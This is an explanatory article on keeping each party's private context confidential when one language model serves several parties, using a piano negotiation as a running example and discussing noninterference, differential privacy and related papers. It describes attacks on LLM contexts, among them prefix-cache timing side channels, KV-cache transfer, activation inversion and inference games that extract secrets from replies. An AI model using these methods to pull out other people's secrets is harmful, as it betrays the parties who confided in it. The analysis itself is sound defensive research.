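# Can each party's context be kept confidential when one model plays several parties?

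## What is shared when one model plays several parties

One large language model often works for several people whose interests differ. The same model may bargain for both a buyer and a seller, argue both sides of a debate before a judge, speak for one member of a group chat, or serve thousands of unrelated customers. Each party the model acts or speaks for is a role. Each party tells the model things that the others are not supposed to learn, and confidentiality between roles means that the others do not learn them. The strongest form of confidentiality would come with a proof, much as differential privacy provably limits how much a published statistic reveals about one person.

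One model might negotiate the sale of a used piano for both a buyer who will pay at most 900 dollars and a seller who will accept as little as 700. Any price in between suits both. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, she can hold out for 895, leaving the buyer only 5 of the 200 dollars they might have split. Some disclosure is unavoidable, though. If the piano sells for 800, the buyer learns that the seller's minimum was no higher than 800, and no confidentiality measure can prevent this if the sale goes ahead.

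### From a context to an answer

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

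The context is everything in that sequence: the documents, the earlier turns, the reply so far, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's words and that the user normally never sees. If the buyer's agent has "pay at most 900" in its system prompt, the number sits in the context like any other token. In the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving systems, the probability of a reply Y to a context X is

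P(Y | X) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

This formula shows why sharing a model does not by itself mean sharing secrets. When the buyer types 900, X changes but θ stays the same. The seller's conversation has its own X, which does not contain the buyer's limit, so the model gives the same probabilities to the seller's replies whether the buyer would pay 900 or 9,000. Jurafsky and Martin write that whatever a model picks up from a prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

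The argument holds only as long as nobody uses the conversation outside its own context. Training on old conversations would change θ, and a memory feature copies text from one context into another. Even an ordinary chat depends on copying, because the model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation that its interface is stateless and that they must send the whole conversation with every request. A newer option, in beta, stores the conversation on the server, so later requests send only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, though deleting it can take up to an hour. So when one customer's words are shown to another, the place to look is the software around the model, which decides what goes into each context.

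Shared weights make it easier to guess what the other party knows. Someone who knows which model speaks for the other side can study how it tends to bargain and use that to interpret its messages. They are drawing inferences from text they were allowed to see, and they can do this better with access to the weights (a white-box observer) than with text alone (a black-box observer).

### Activations and the KV cache

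Between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out lie the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way. Modern language models are transformers, networks of many stacked layers, and each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one. The mixing step is called attention. In the previous year's draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, derive it as follows. Every token i gets three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer compares the query of the current token with the key of each token j up to and including it, by the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. It rescales the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and then takes the weighted sum of the values:

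outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j ≤ i

The model's computation does not mark tokens as the buyer's or the seller's. If both parties' price limits are in the context, every later position can use both, and only training determines how much it does.

The sum never runs past i, so the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally. Keys and values for text already processed therefore never change, and serving software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The first phase, prefill, processes the prompt and fills the cache. The second, decode, produces the reply token by token, reading the whole cache and adding one entry at each step.

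These caches take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how serving systems manage them, gives the size in bytes as 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 320 KiB per token, so a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 40 GiB, and a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each take nearly 1 TiB. Providers therefore have good reason to store a cache once and use it for as many requests as possible.

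A model's activations apparently preserve all of the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models almost surely send different input texts to different activations. The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them, so they also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs with the same activations. They then built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to the full list of next-token probabilities.

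A reader of the sampled text gets far less, only one draw from each of those lists. If the buyer's agent writes "I can offer 750", the buyer's limit could be 800, 900 or 2,000, but the activations behind that sentence are compatible with only one brief.

### Four arrangements

What the seller could learn about the 900 depends on how somebody has wired the two roles together.

| Arrangement | What the seller's side could observe | Where it occurs |
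|---|---|---|
| 1. One context holds both secrets | Text that the model produced with both limits in view | A neutral mediator; nearly the same, a group-chat assistant |
| 2. Separate contexts exchange only text | The messages the buyer's agent chose to send | Delegated negotiation; debate between two copies of a model |
| 3. Separate contexts exchange activations or KV caches | Internal numbers computed from the buyer's text | Teams of agents built for speed |
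| 4. Separate contexts never communicate but share a cache or a batch | Its own answers and how long they took | A service with many customers |

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting both parties' private information into one context, with a model serving as the trusted third party they lack. Its simplest example is a classic cryptography problem in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted input (a 32-bit integer) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). The model must be stateless and good enough to get the answer right, and the routes by which information enters and leaves must be fixed and open to checking.

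Restricting the mediator's output limits how much it can leak. A choice between two words carries at most one bit, however badly the model behaves. A piano mediator that may answer only "deal" or "no deal" could tell the seller that the buyer's limit is at least 700, and not much else. If the mediator instead names a price by splitting the difference between the two limits, it might announce 800. A buyer who knows the rule and her own limit of 900 can double the price, subtract 900 and get the seller's exact limit of 700. The model has applied the agreed rule correctly, and the rule itself revealed the seller's limit. A mediator that converses freely has no comparable cap on what it can leak, because the buyer's 900 is in its context when it computes every word it addresses to the seller.

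Group-chat assistants come close to this. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of simulated workplaces in which the assistant speaks for one employee in a team of 20. Its context holds summaries of that employee's earlier private conversations, which include details such as health conditions or family duties, followed by the group's messages. Everyone in the group sees every reply. With N recipients and K private facts, there are N × K pairs of fact and recipient, and a reply is a leak if it reveals even one fact to one recipient who shouldn't have it. Unlike the piano mediator, the assistant openly represents one person, so most of the secrets it holds are that person's.

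The obvious fix is to give each party a separate context. One copy of the model gets the buyer's brief, another gets the seller's, and they send each other messages. The seller's agent then computes its replies from only its own brief and the transcript. For a given transcript, the probabilities of those replies don't depend on the buyer's limit, so information about the limit can reach the seller's agent only through text that a person could read.

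An agent can still reveal its party's secrets in the messages it writes, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The answers went into a separate system prompt for each person's agent, and the agents then haggled in a shared Slack channel without human intervention. In the run that counted, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 represented both buyers and sellers and closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In a run where all agents were Opus, one agent looking for a bicycle announced in its opening post that it had up to 100 dollars to spend. The seller asked for 75 and they settled on 65. The disclosure did no harm because the organisers had given everybody the same 100 dollars. But if a piano buyer's agent had opened with a private limit of "up to 900", the seller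 would have learned that limit even though the two agents' contexts were separate.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to help a less expert judge find the right one, and the same model usually plays both debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both, assigned one the true statement and the other the false one, and gave each three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the transcripts of earlier rounds. The experimenters also recorded what judges believed beforehand and kept it from the debaters, who could otherwise have tailored their arguments to it.

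Writing everything out as text is slow and loses detail, so some developers let agents pass their KV caches to each other directly. The receiving agent then doesn't have to process the material again. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a group of agents, each with a task and a private input, in which agent i sends agent j some function of its keys and values. In the simplest case, agent i sends the raw cache unchanged. On a model of the size above, a 500-token brief for the piano buyer would become a cache of roughly 156 MiB.

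When the receiver is a copy of the same model, sending it the buyer's cache comes close to pasting the buyer's brief into the seller's context, because the seller's agent can attend to the token "900" as if it had read it. This is arguably worse than openly merging the two contexts, since the transcript shows no trace of the transfer and a human auditor would find nothing to object to. Asif and colleagues consider observers who reach the caches through a compromised agent, logs or shared memory. The sender can still safely share a cache that stops before the first private token, because information flows only forward and such a cache cannot depend on anything private.

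Finally, the buyer and the seller may have no connection except that their apps rent the same model from the same provider. Each is then a tenant, a customer whose requests run on the same serving system as other customers' requests. No text passes between their contexts, but the system can save work across them in two ways. With prefix caching, a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one reuses the earlier request's KV cache for that text. With batching, the hardware computes a group of requests together. In the continuous batching that Li and colleagues describe, requests can join or leave the group at every decoding step, and they share one pool of memory.

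Reusing a cached prefix should not change the answer, since the same tokens yield the same keys and values, but it does shorten the wait. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token of a reply when a 2,119-token prefix was new to the system and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. The common serving engines look up the cache by the tokens alone, regardless of who sent them, so a fast reply can mean that someone else recently sent the same text. In Addagada's threat model, a tenant can send any request and time its own replies to the millisecond, but it cannot time anyone else's replies, read the graphics processor's memory or send requests in another tenant's name.

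Batching appears to expose less, because each request keeps its own record of which memory blocks belong to it. Whether requests in the same batch can still alter one another's answers has to be tested experimentally. These arrangements can also occur together. For example, two agents that exchange only text may share a server and its cache.

### Who might be looking

The seller's side, another role in the same task, is the observer with the most to gain from learning the 900. It sees what the arrangement delivers to it and can ask questions, so it is more dangerous than a passive reader. Another customer of the service sees only its own traffic and may not know that the buyer exists. A reader of the transcript, such as a debate judge, an auditor or a colleague in the Slack channel, sees every message in the second arrangement but not what passes between caches in the third.

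In an ordinary service, the provider's computers process both briefs unencrypted, so the provider could read the 900 and the 700 under all four arrangements. Separating the contexts doesn't prevent this. Keeping secrets from the provider requires different tools. The main practical one is the trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders check which program is running.

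Shumailov and colleagues hoped to host their mediator in such hardware, but reported in January 2025 that the sealed modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors did not ensure the confidentiality of data in memory and had no mechanism to guarantee statelessness. Operators therefore had to isolate the machines by other means and take steps such as switching the power off and on. For outsiders to check the system fully, operators also had to publish the deployment code and often the model, which excludes most commercial models. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the mediator could still expose the buyer by including the 900 in its reply to the seller.

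## What a confidentiality guarantee would have to say

A guarantee that a model's replies keep the buyer's limit of 900 secret has to compare two runs of the system, one with that limit in the buyer's context and one with, say, 800. If the seller's side sees much the same thing both times, it learns little about the limit. A single transcript can't show whether the limit leaked, because a reply such as "I can offer 750" reveals something about it only if a different limit would have made the buyer's agent more or less likely to write that reply.

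### Noninterference

The strictest standard allows no difference at all. Let c and c′ be two versions of the buyer's context that differ only in the secret, and let O be everything the observer sees, for any fixed way of asking questions. Noninterference holds if

Pr[O = o | c] = Pr[O = o | c′] for every possible o

For a deterministic program, this means the same output both times. A language model samples its words, so the probabilities of its outputs have to match instead, a property called probabilistic noninterference. A proof covers only what O includes, which might be the text of the replies but not their timing.

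Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, write the property for programs that talk to language models:

if C, e ∼ₙ C′, e′ then ⟦C, e⟧ₙ = ⟦C′, e′⟧ₙ

Here C is the conversation so far and e is the program. The sign ∼ₙ means that two starting points look identical to an observer with clearance n, and the double brackets stand for the distribution of final results as that observer sees them.

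Programs can also hang, or stop because a security check blocks them, and whether they stop may depend on the secret. Garby and colleagues therefore use a weaker, termination-insensitive form. It allows the two distributions to differ as long as some distribution, with total probability at most one, gives every result at least as much probability as either of them does. The two then differ by at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. If the agent fails to finish 2% of the time with a limit of 900 and 4% of the time with 800, the distributions are at most 3% apart, on a measure defined below. That is small for one run, but an observer who can trigger thousands of runs may learn more from each one.

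Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, call noninterference too strong to obtain in practice. That seems right for a party whose answers have to depend on the secret, but too pessimistic otherwise. Another customer of the same service doesn't need answers that depend on the buyer's limit, so it is reasonable to demand exact noninterference for that customer. A shared cache makes this hard to achieve, because any saving the customer can notice also reveals information.

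### Telling two secrets apart

When the distributions do differ, total variation distance measures by how much. For distributions μ and ν it is

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|

with the sum running over all outcomes q. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

Suppose the buyer's agent opens at either 700 or 750. It chooses 750 in 60% of cases when its limit is 900, and in 30% when its limit is 800. The distance between the two distributions of offers is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A seller who guesses "900" whenever she sees 750 is right in 60% of the cases where the limit is 900 (the true positive rate) and wrong in 30% of the cases where it is 800 (the false positive rate). Her advantage is the difference between these rates, also 0.3, and no way of guessing from the opening offer does better. If both limits were equally likely beforehand, she is right 65%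 of the time, compared with 50% without seeing the offer.

A real observer asks questions and puts the answers together. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, describe this as a predicate inference game. A predicate φ is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as "is the limit at least 850?", and the game goes as follows:

1. A challenger draws a model M and a context c, and keeps c hidden.
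2. For k rounds, the attacker picks a prompt pᵢ from a permitted set and receives a reply rᵢ sampled from M(pᵢ, c).
3. The attacker guesses yes or no, and wins if the guess equals φ(c).

The attacker knows the model and how contexts are distributed, so it can practise beforehand on contexts it has written itself. The best attacker computes how likely the replies would be under "yes" and under "no", then guesses the answer that makes them more likely. Its advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts. A secret with more than two possible values needs more than one yes-or-no predicate. A four-digit PIN takes 14, because 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000, the number of possible PINs.

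The game suits experiments, but they can only establish a lower bound on leakage. If an attacker reaches an advantage of 0.3, at least that much leaks, but an advantage of 0.02 may only mean that the attacker is poor. A guarantee needs an upper bound that holds for every attacker.

### Differential privacy and 10,000 PINs

Differential privacy supplies such a bound. In the form that Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, give, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of databases X and X′ that differ in one entry and every set S of results,

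Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

In (ε, δ)-differential privacy, two databases are neighbours if they differ in one entry. We can apply the same condition to a role's context by replacing the databases with two versions of that context and letting M be the system that produces what the other side sees. If ε = δ = 0, the condition is noninterference between neighbours. If only ε = 0, it requires the total variation distance between M's output distributions on neighbours to be at most δ.

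The parameter ε limits how far any output can shift the odds. The parameter δ allows the system to fail outright with some probability, so δ = 0.01 would permit an agent that prints its whole context in one conversation out of a hundred. Benthall and Cummings therefore say values like 10⁻⁶ are preferable. For ε, they report that early theorists suggested 0.1 or 0.01, that practitioners have since preferred 1 to 8, and that Apple faced a backlash when outsiders suspected it of using 42.

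What does an ε of 5 mean for a secret? Suppose a context contains a PIN, all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, δ is 0 and any two PINs count as neighbours. After seeing an output o, the observer uses Bayes' rule, which gives a PIN p the probability Pr[o | p] divided by the sum of Pr[o | q] over all 10,000 PINs q. Differential privacy makes each of the 9,999 other terms at least e^(−ε) · Pr[o | p]. The chance of naming the right PIN is therefore at most

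1 / (1 + 9999e^(−ε))

This is a special case of a theorem by Alvim and colleagues, which covers u individuals with v possible values each. They also proved that the bound is tight. An ε-private system reaches it by reporting the true PIN with probability e^ε / (9999 + e^ε) and otherwise reporting a wrong one chosen at random.

If the system protects each digit separately, two PINs are neighbours only if they differ in a single digit. Then u = 4 and v = 10, and the theorem's bound becomes (e^ε / (9 + e^ε))⁴.

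| ε | Names the PIN, whole PIN protected | Names the PIN, each digit protected | Tells two given PINs apart, whole PIN protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.29% | 73% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 79% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 23% | 98.8% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.8% | 99.995% |

All entries are upper bounds on the observer's success. At ε = 5, an observer who knows nothing about the PIN will almost certainly fail to name it, while one who has narrowed it down to two candidates may be nearly sure which is right. The buyer's price limit is closer to the second case, because someone selling a used piano already knows that some limits are far more likely than others.

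Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from the system, but it does not limit what they know afterward. If the seller already thinks there is a 30% chance that the limit is 900, an ε of 1 allows the system's output to raise her estimate as high as about 54%.

### What counts as one secret

The PIN table shows that ε means little until we specify the protected unit, which is what may differ between neighbouring contexts. We could choose this unit in several ways for one role's context, and the choices give very different guarantees.

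The smallest units a guarantee can protect are characters and words. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the character, in the local form of differential privacy, where users randomise their own data before they send it. Anything longer than one character gets weaker protection, because changing k characters multiplies the bound ε by k. With ε = 1 per character, two passport numbers that differ in all nine characters can produce the same output with probabilities that differ by a factor of up to e⁹, or about 8,100. Protecting individual words has the further problem that the agent can reveal the same fact in other words. Suppose the buyer has told her agent that a flood destroyed her old piano last week. Hiding the word "flood" does little if the agent then asks about delivery to a house that is being dried out.

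In a negotiation, the natural unit to protect is often a named field, such as the price limit. The guarantee then covers the whole number, however many tokens it takes, but nothing else in the brief. The designer can decide which values of the field count as neighbours. If only limits within 10 dollars of each other count, the seller can't easily tell a limit of 900 dollars from one of 890, but she may well be able to tell it from one of 600.

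The largest unit a guarantee could protect is the whole context. Any two contexts are then neighbours, so at a small ε the agent has to write nearly the same messages whether its client is a buyer with 900 dollars, a buyer with 90, or a buyer who wants a different item. This keeps the context confidential, but the agent can't use it to help the client.

A guarantee can be based on what a deployment needs to protect rather than on the format of the data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, points to two older generalisations of differential privacy that allow this, Pufferfish and Blowfish. Someone still has to write down what needs protecting before the agent reads the brief.

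### How the budget runs out

A reply consists of many tokens, and each of them can leak a little. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the ratios multiply and the exponents add:

ε_total = Σ εₜ and δ_total = Σ δₜ

This rule, called sequential composition, holds even if the observer chooses each question after reading the previous answer. The privacy budget is the total privacy loss that the designer will accept.

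Suppose every token satisfies ε = 0.01, which is very strict. A reply of 100 tokens then has a total ε of 1, and ten such replies have a total of 10. The observer's maximum chance of guessing the PIN rises from 0.03% after the first reply to 69% after the tenth. Once the total reaches the allowed limit, the system has to stop replying to that observer or answer from a context without the secret.

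Accepting a small δ stretches the budget a good deal, because the leaks from a thousand tokens rarely all point in the same direction. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, uses this form of the advanced composition theorem, for T steps that each cost ε₀:

ε_total ≤ √(2T ln(1/δ)) · ε₀ + T · ε₀²

With 1,000 tokens, ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is about 1.8 instead of 10, and the observer's chance of naming the PIN is at most about 0.06%. The first term grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so making the conversation four times as long roughly doubles the total.

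Leakage budgets also add up across conversations. If a buyer sends her agent to five piano sellers with the same price limit and the sellers compare notes, they can together learn up to five budgets' worth of information about that limit. A single seller can do the same by starting new conversations under different names.

### Why a negotiator has to leak

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, prohibits the buyer's agent from revealing its price limit in a message and from accepting a price above that limit. An agent can follow both rules and still violate noninterference, because the second rule makes its behaviour depend on the secret limit.

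Suppose the piano's seller asks for 850. An agent with a limit of 800 accepts with probability 0. Under noninterference, an agent with a limit of 900 must accept with the same probability, so it has to turn down a price within its client's limit. In general, a buyer's agent that satisfies noninterference can accept only prices within every possible buyer's limit.

Under pure differential privacy, if an agent with one limit never accepts a price, an agent with a neighbouring limit can never accept it either, however large ε is, because e^ε times 0 is still 0. Adding δ allows a small probability of acceptance. Suppose limits up to 10 dollars apart count as neighbours, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. An agent with a limit of 849 never accepts a price of 850, so an agent with a limit of 859 may accept it with probability at most δ. The permitted probability grows with each further step, but for an agent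 with a limit of 900 it is still only about 0.02%. A strong guarantee is therefore close to incompatible with a limit that the agent never breaks.

Offers and messages can leak information too, just as acceptance does. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), neither side knows whether any price suits both, and each has to infer it from the other's offers and messages. Some inference is part of bargaining. Rani gives the example of Alice, whose agent may spend up to 3,000 dollars on health insurance. The agent offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950. It never mentions the budget, and cryptography could hide the number itself perfectly, but the shrinking increases suggest a limit close to 3,000.

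Rani's remedy is to add random noise to each offer, because otherwise the offers climb to the price limit θ by the last round. The protected input is θ, the output is the sequence of offers, and two limits are neighbours if they differ by at most Δ. The noise's standard deviation σₜ starts at no more than 0.25, on a scale where the range of limits is 1, and shrinks each round but never falls below 0.05. The privacy loss in each round is Δ/σₜ.

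Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations. Without noise, three kinds of attacker estimated the limit to within 0.05 in 82 to 83% of cases. With noise, the same attackers, still trained only on offers without it, did so in 32.5 to 40.2% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would do so in about 10%. An attacker that adapted to the noise reached 34.1%, compared with 32.5% for the same kind of attacker without the adaptation. The share of successful negotiations fell from 97.0% without noise to 90.4% with it.

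These are useful reductions, but the formal guarantee adds almost nothing to them. In the tested setting Δ was 1 and there were three rounds, so the last round alone added 1/0.05 = 20 to the privacy loss and the other two added more than 4 each. A total above 28 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of over a trillion. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and relies on the measured attacks instead. The formula Δ/σₜ also omits a factor of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) that the standard theorem for this kind of noise includes, so the actual privacy loss is higher. The attacker in Rani's threat model also sees the time between offers, but the noise affects only the prices.

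In the experiments, the agent capped every offer at θ, the most its client could pay, but an observer can learn θ from where the offers stop. The proof therefore assumes a higher, public cap, which Rani recommends for deployment. An agent with that cap will sometimes bid more than its client can pay. In the last round the offer before noise equals θ, so symmetrical noise would put about half of the final offers above θ.

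In practice, a guarantee must then specify how much may leak, and a sensible baseline is what a sale unavoidably reveals. The guarantee could treat that information as public and compare only contexts that lead to the same sale. A buyer with a limit of 850 and one with a limit of 900 would then have to look the same throughout a negotiation that ends at a price of 800. A mediator that announces only whether there is a deal meets this standard, but Alice's agent doesn't.

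### Which flows are appropriate

All of these definitions measure the size of a leak. Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, instead concerns whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Benthall and Cummings write a norm as a list of five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it may be sent. For example, a family doctor may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral.

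The two approaches can give opposite results. After the sale, the buyer's agent has to give the seller a delivery address. Measured by ε, this is about as bad as a leak can get, but the buyer wants the seller to have the address. Conversely, leaking one bit can be a serious violation if it reveals whether an employee is pregnant. Contextual integrity also counts missing flows of information as failures. Benthall and Cummings note that privacy would suffer if patients could not tell their doctors about their health. By contrast, a model that never says anything satisfies noninterference.

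Contextual integrity, on the other hand, has no algorithm. It can classify the agent's "up to 900" as a breach, but it can't add up the slight hints in forty polite messages. Benthall and Cummings propose combining it with differential privacy by adding a sixth item to the norm for the technical properties of the flow, such as "with ε = 1/2". The norms of the setting would then guide the choice of ε, which differential privacy leaves open.

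Some researchers doubt that differential privacy suits language at all. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to using it for prompts. First, it hides only the differences between neighbours, so whatever they have in common stays visible. If noise replaces the name of a drug with that of a similar drug, the reader still learns what illness the user probably has. Second, language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Protecting a whole conversation takes a prohibitive amount of noise, while protecting single words rarely hides anything. Third, neighbours have to be measurably similar, which usually means close together in a model's numerical representation of text, and that may not match closeness in meaning.

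They also found 11 publicly available prompt-privacy tools, none of which relied on differential privacy, although a significant part of the research literature does.

Part of this criticism concerns a different arrangement. Ganesh and colleagues study the case where users distrust the provider and therefore scramble the prompt before the model reads it. When the observer is another role, the model can read the true brief, and only its replies need protection. DP-Fusion takes this approach by limiting how much marked parts of a context can change the next-token probabilities. The brief still names the right drug, so the damage to the model's answers should be smaller.

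A designer can also answer the objection about shared information by declaring all drugs, or all illnesses, to be neighbours, but this requires more noise. No useful system can avoid this trade-off. Alvim and colleagues recount that the statistician Tore Dalenius asked that a database reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it, and that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this requirement.

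The other two objections are much weaker for a price limit, which is one field with distances in dollars. They still apply to whatever the buyer tells her agent about why she needs a piano by Saturday, such as a flood or a divorce. *PIMENTO* (2026) partly combines norms with differential privacy. It turns rules written in plain language into database views that define what information may flow, then applies differential privacy to the answers. This works because a database has rows and columns, whereas a conversation has no marked boundaries between one secret and the next. Ganesh and colleagues are also sceptical of attempts to turn contextual integrity into software, because these tend to reduce it to fixed lists of sensitive items.

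### Can training or instructions bring disclosure to zero?

Developers mostly protect secrets by telling or training the model to keep them. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that this can't guarantee secrecy. Language models use a function called softmax to turn each token's score into a probability, which is always above zero. Instructions and training can therefore make a secret's tokens very unlikely, but they can't rule them out.

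The theorem concerns a context with a secret s, followed by an attacker's text of N tokens, and rests on two assumptions:

1. At each position t there is a "leakage-triggering event" Eₜ with a probability above some fixed η > 0.
2. If the model completes a task that needs the secret, then at least one such event occurs.

The probability that none of the N events happens is at most (1 − η)^N, which is no more than e^(−ηN). So for any model that does its task,

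Pr[disclosure] ≥ 1 − e^(−ηN)

and this approaches 1 as N grows.

The proof wrongly counts positions in the attacker's text. The model samples tokens only when it writes, so N would have to count the sampled tokens or replies. The first assumption also needs a single floor η for all positions, and the fact that softmax probabilities are positive doesn't determine how low that floor is. With η = 10⁻¹², a million tokens give a bound of one in a million, which many people would accept. Moon and colleagues write that even a very small η leads to near-certain leakage in practice, but this is true only if N is much larger than 1/η.

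The second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion. The proof counts a trigger as a disclosure, so if a successful task always involves a trigger, it always involves a disclosure, whatever N is. Moon and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a model that has processed the secret must reflect it in its output probabilities. But softmax gives the secret's tokens a positive probability even in models that have never seen the secret.

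This last point matters most for confidentiality. A positive probability shows that a model can print a secret, but the output carries information about the secret only if its probability varies with the secret. Suppose a model with no PIN in its context prints random four-digit numbers, all equally likely. After 50,000 of them, there is a 99.3% chance that it has printed the buyer's PIN, so by the theorem's measure it has almost certainly disclosed the secret. But the PIN had no effect on the numbers, so nobody can learn anything about it from them, and noninterference holds exactly.

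Pure differential privacy requires positive probabilities, because if an output is possible under one PIN and impossible under another, no finite ε can bound the ratio of its two probabilities. Token masking sets the probability of the secret's tokens to exactly zero, so a model that can print every four-digit number except 4821 reveals the PIN. Moon and colleagues nevertheless list masking among the constraints that prevent disclosure. Fairoze and colleagues found that even without masking, models told to protect a number tend to avoid it in unrelated answers, and that an attacker can exploit the avoidance.

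The experiments in *TRAP* don't test the theorem either. Moon and colleagues gave 22 models documents with private fields, such as passport numbers, and measured whether each model could use a field in a tool call and whether it revealed the field to someone who asked. Where the model allowed it, they sampled at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely token, so disclosures in this setting didn't come from unlikely tokens turning up by chance. Every model that did more than 60% of the tasks correctly also revealed the private field in more than 73% of cases. The basic prompt used for this result had no instruction about privacy, so the result mostly shows that models answer questions. Prompts that forbade disclosure reduced it but also lowered task accuracy, and none that Moon and colleagues wrote or optimised achieved both high accuracy and high privacy.

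Their practical remedy, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to replace each private value with a placeholder before the model reads the document. A tool swaps the real value back in after the model has committed to its action. When the researchers marked the private regions precisely, all tested models kept the field private in at least 90% of cases and did their tasks about as well as before. The remaining failures came from incomplete masking and from clues elsewhere, such as an age and a birth month that together give away a date of birth. A placeholder can hide a passport number because the model only has to pass it on. A placeholder could also hide the buyer's 900, with a tool that compares it with each price, but the agent's decisions to accept or refuse would still depend on that number.

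## Differentially private text generation and its audits

Replacing a secret with a placeholder works as long as the model doesn't need the secret. When the model does need it, a designer can let the model read everything and limit how much the secret changes each token of the reply. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) does this by running the model both with and without the secret and keeping the output close to the run without it. In the paper's example, a hospital chatbot answers patients' questions from a database of medical notes. A model would first paraphrase each note using DP-Fusion, and the chatbot would then work from the paraphrases.

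### How DP-Fusion writes a token

1. A tagger marks the sensitive spans and sorts them into m groups, such as names, dates and code numbers. Everything else counts as public.
2. The model runs on the public text alone, with underscores in place of the sensitive spans. This gives next-token probabilities p_pub.
3. The model also runs once for each group i, on the public text plus that one group, which gives pᵢ.
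4. For each group, the software forms the mixture λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p_pub. It picks the largest λᵢ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of p_pub.
5. The software averages the m mixtures, samples one token from the average, adds it to every context and starts again.

The distance in step 4 is the Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^α

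DP-Fusion uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) over outcomes x drawn from P. Capping this divergence still allows a few large ratios on rare outcomes, whereas pure differential privacy limits the largest ratio. The divergence from P to Q can differ from the one from Q to P, so DP-Fusion applies its cap, written αβ, in both directions. Thareja and colleagues prove that the divergence never falls as λ rises, so a bisection search can find the largest λ the cap permits.

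Suppose the piano buyer's agent opens at 750 in 60% of cases when it can read her limit of 900, and in 30% of cases when underscores hide the limit. In the remaining cases it opens at 700. If the limit is the only protected group, a cap of 0.01 permits a λ of about 0.15, and the agent opens at 750 in about 35% of cases. A cap of 0.1 permits a λ of about 0.5 and raises this to 45%. With more groups, each one has less influence because its mixture is one of m in the average.

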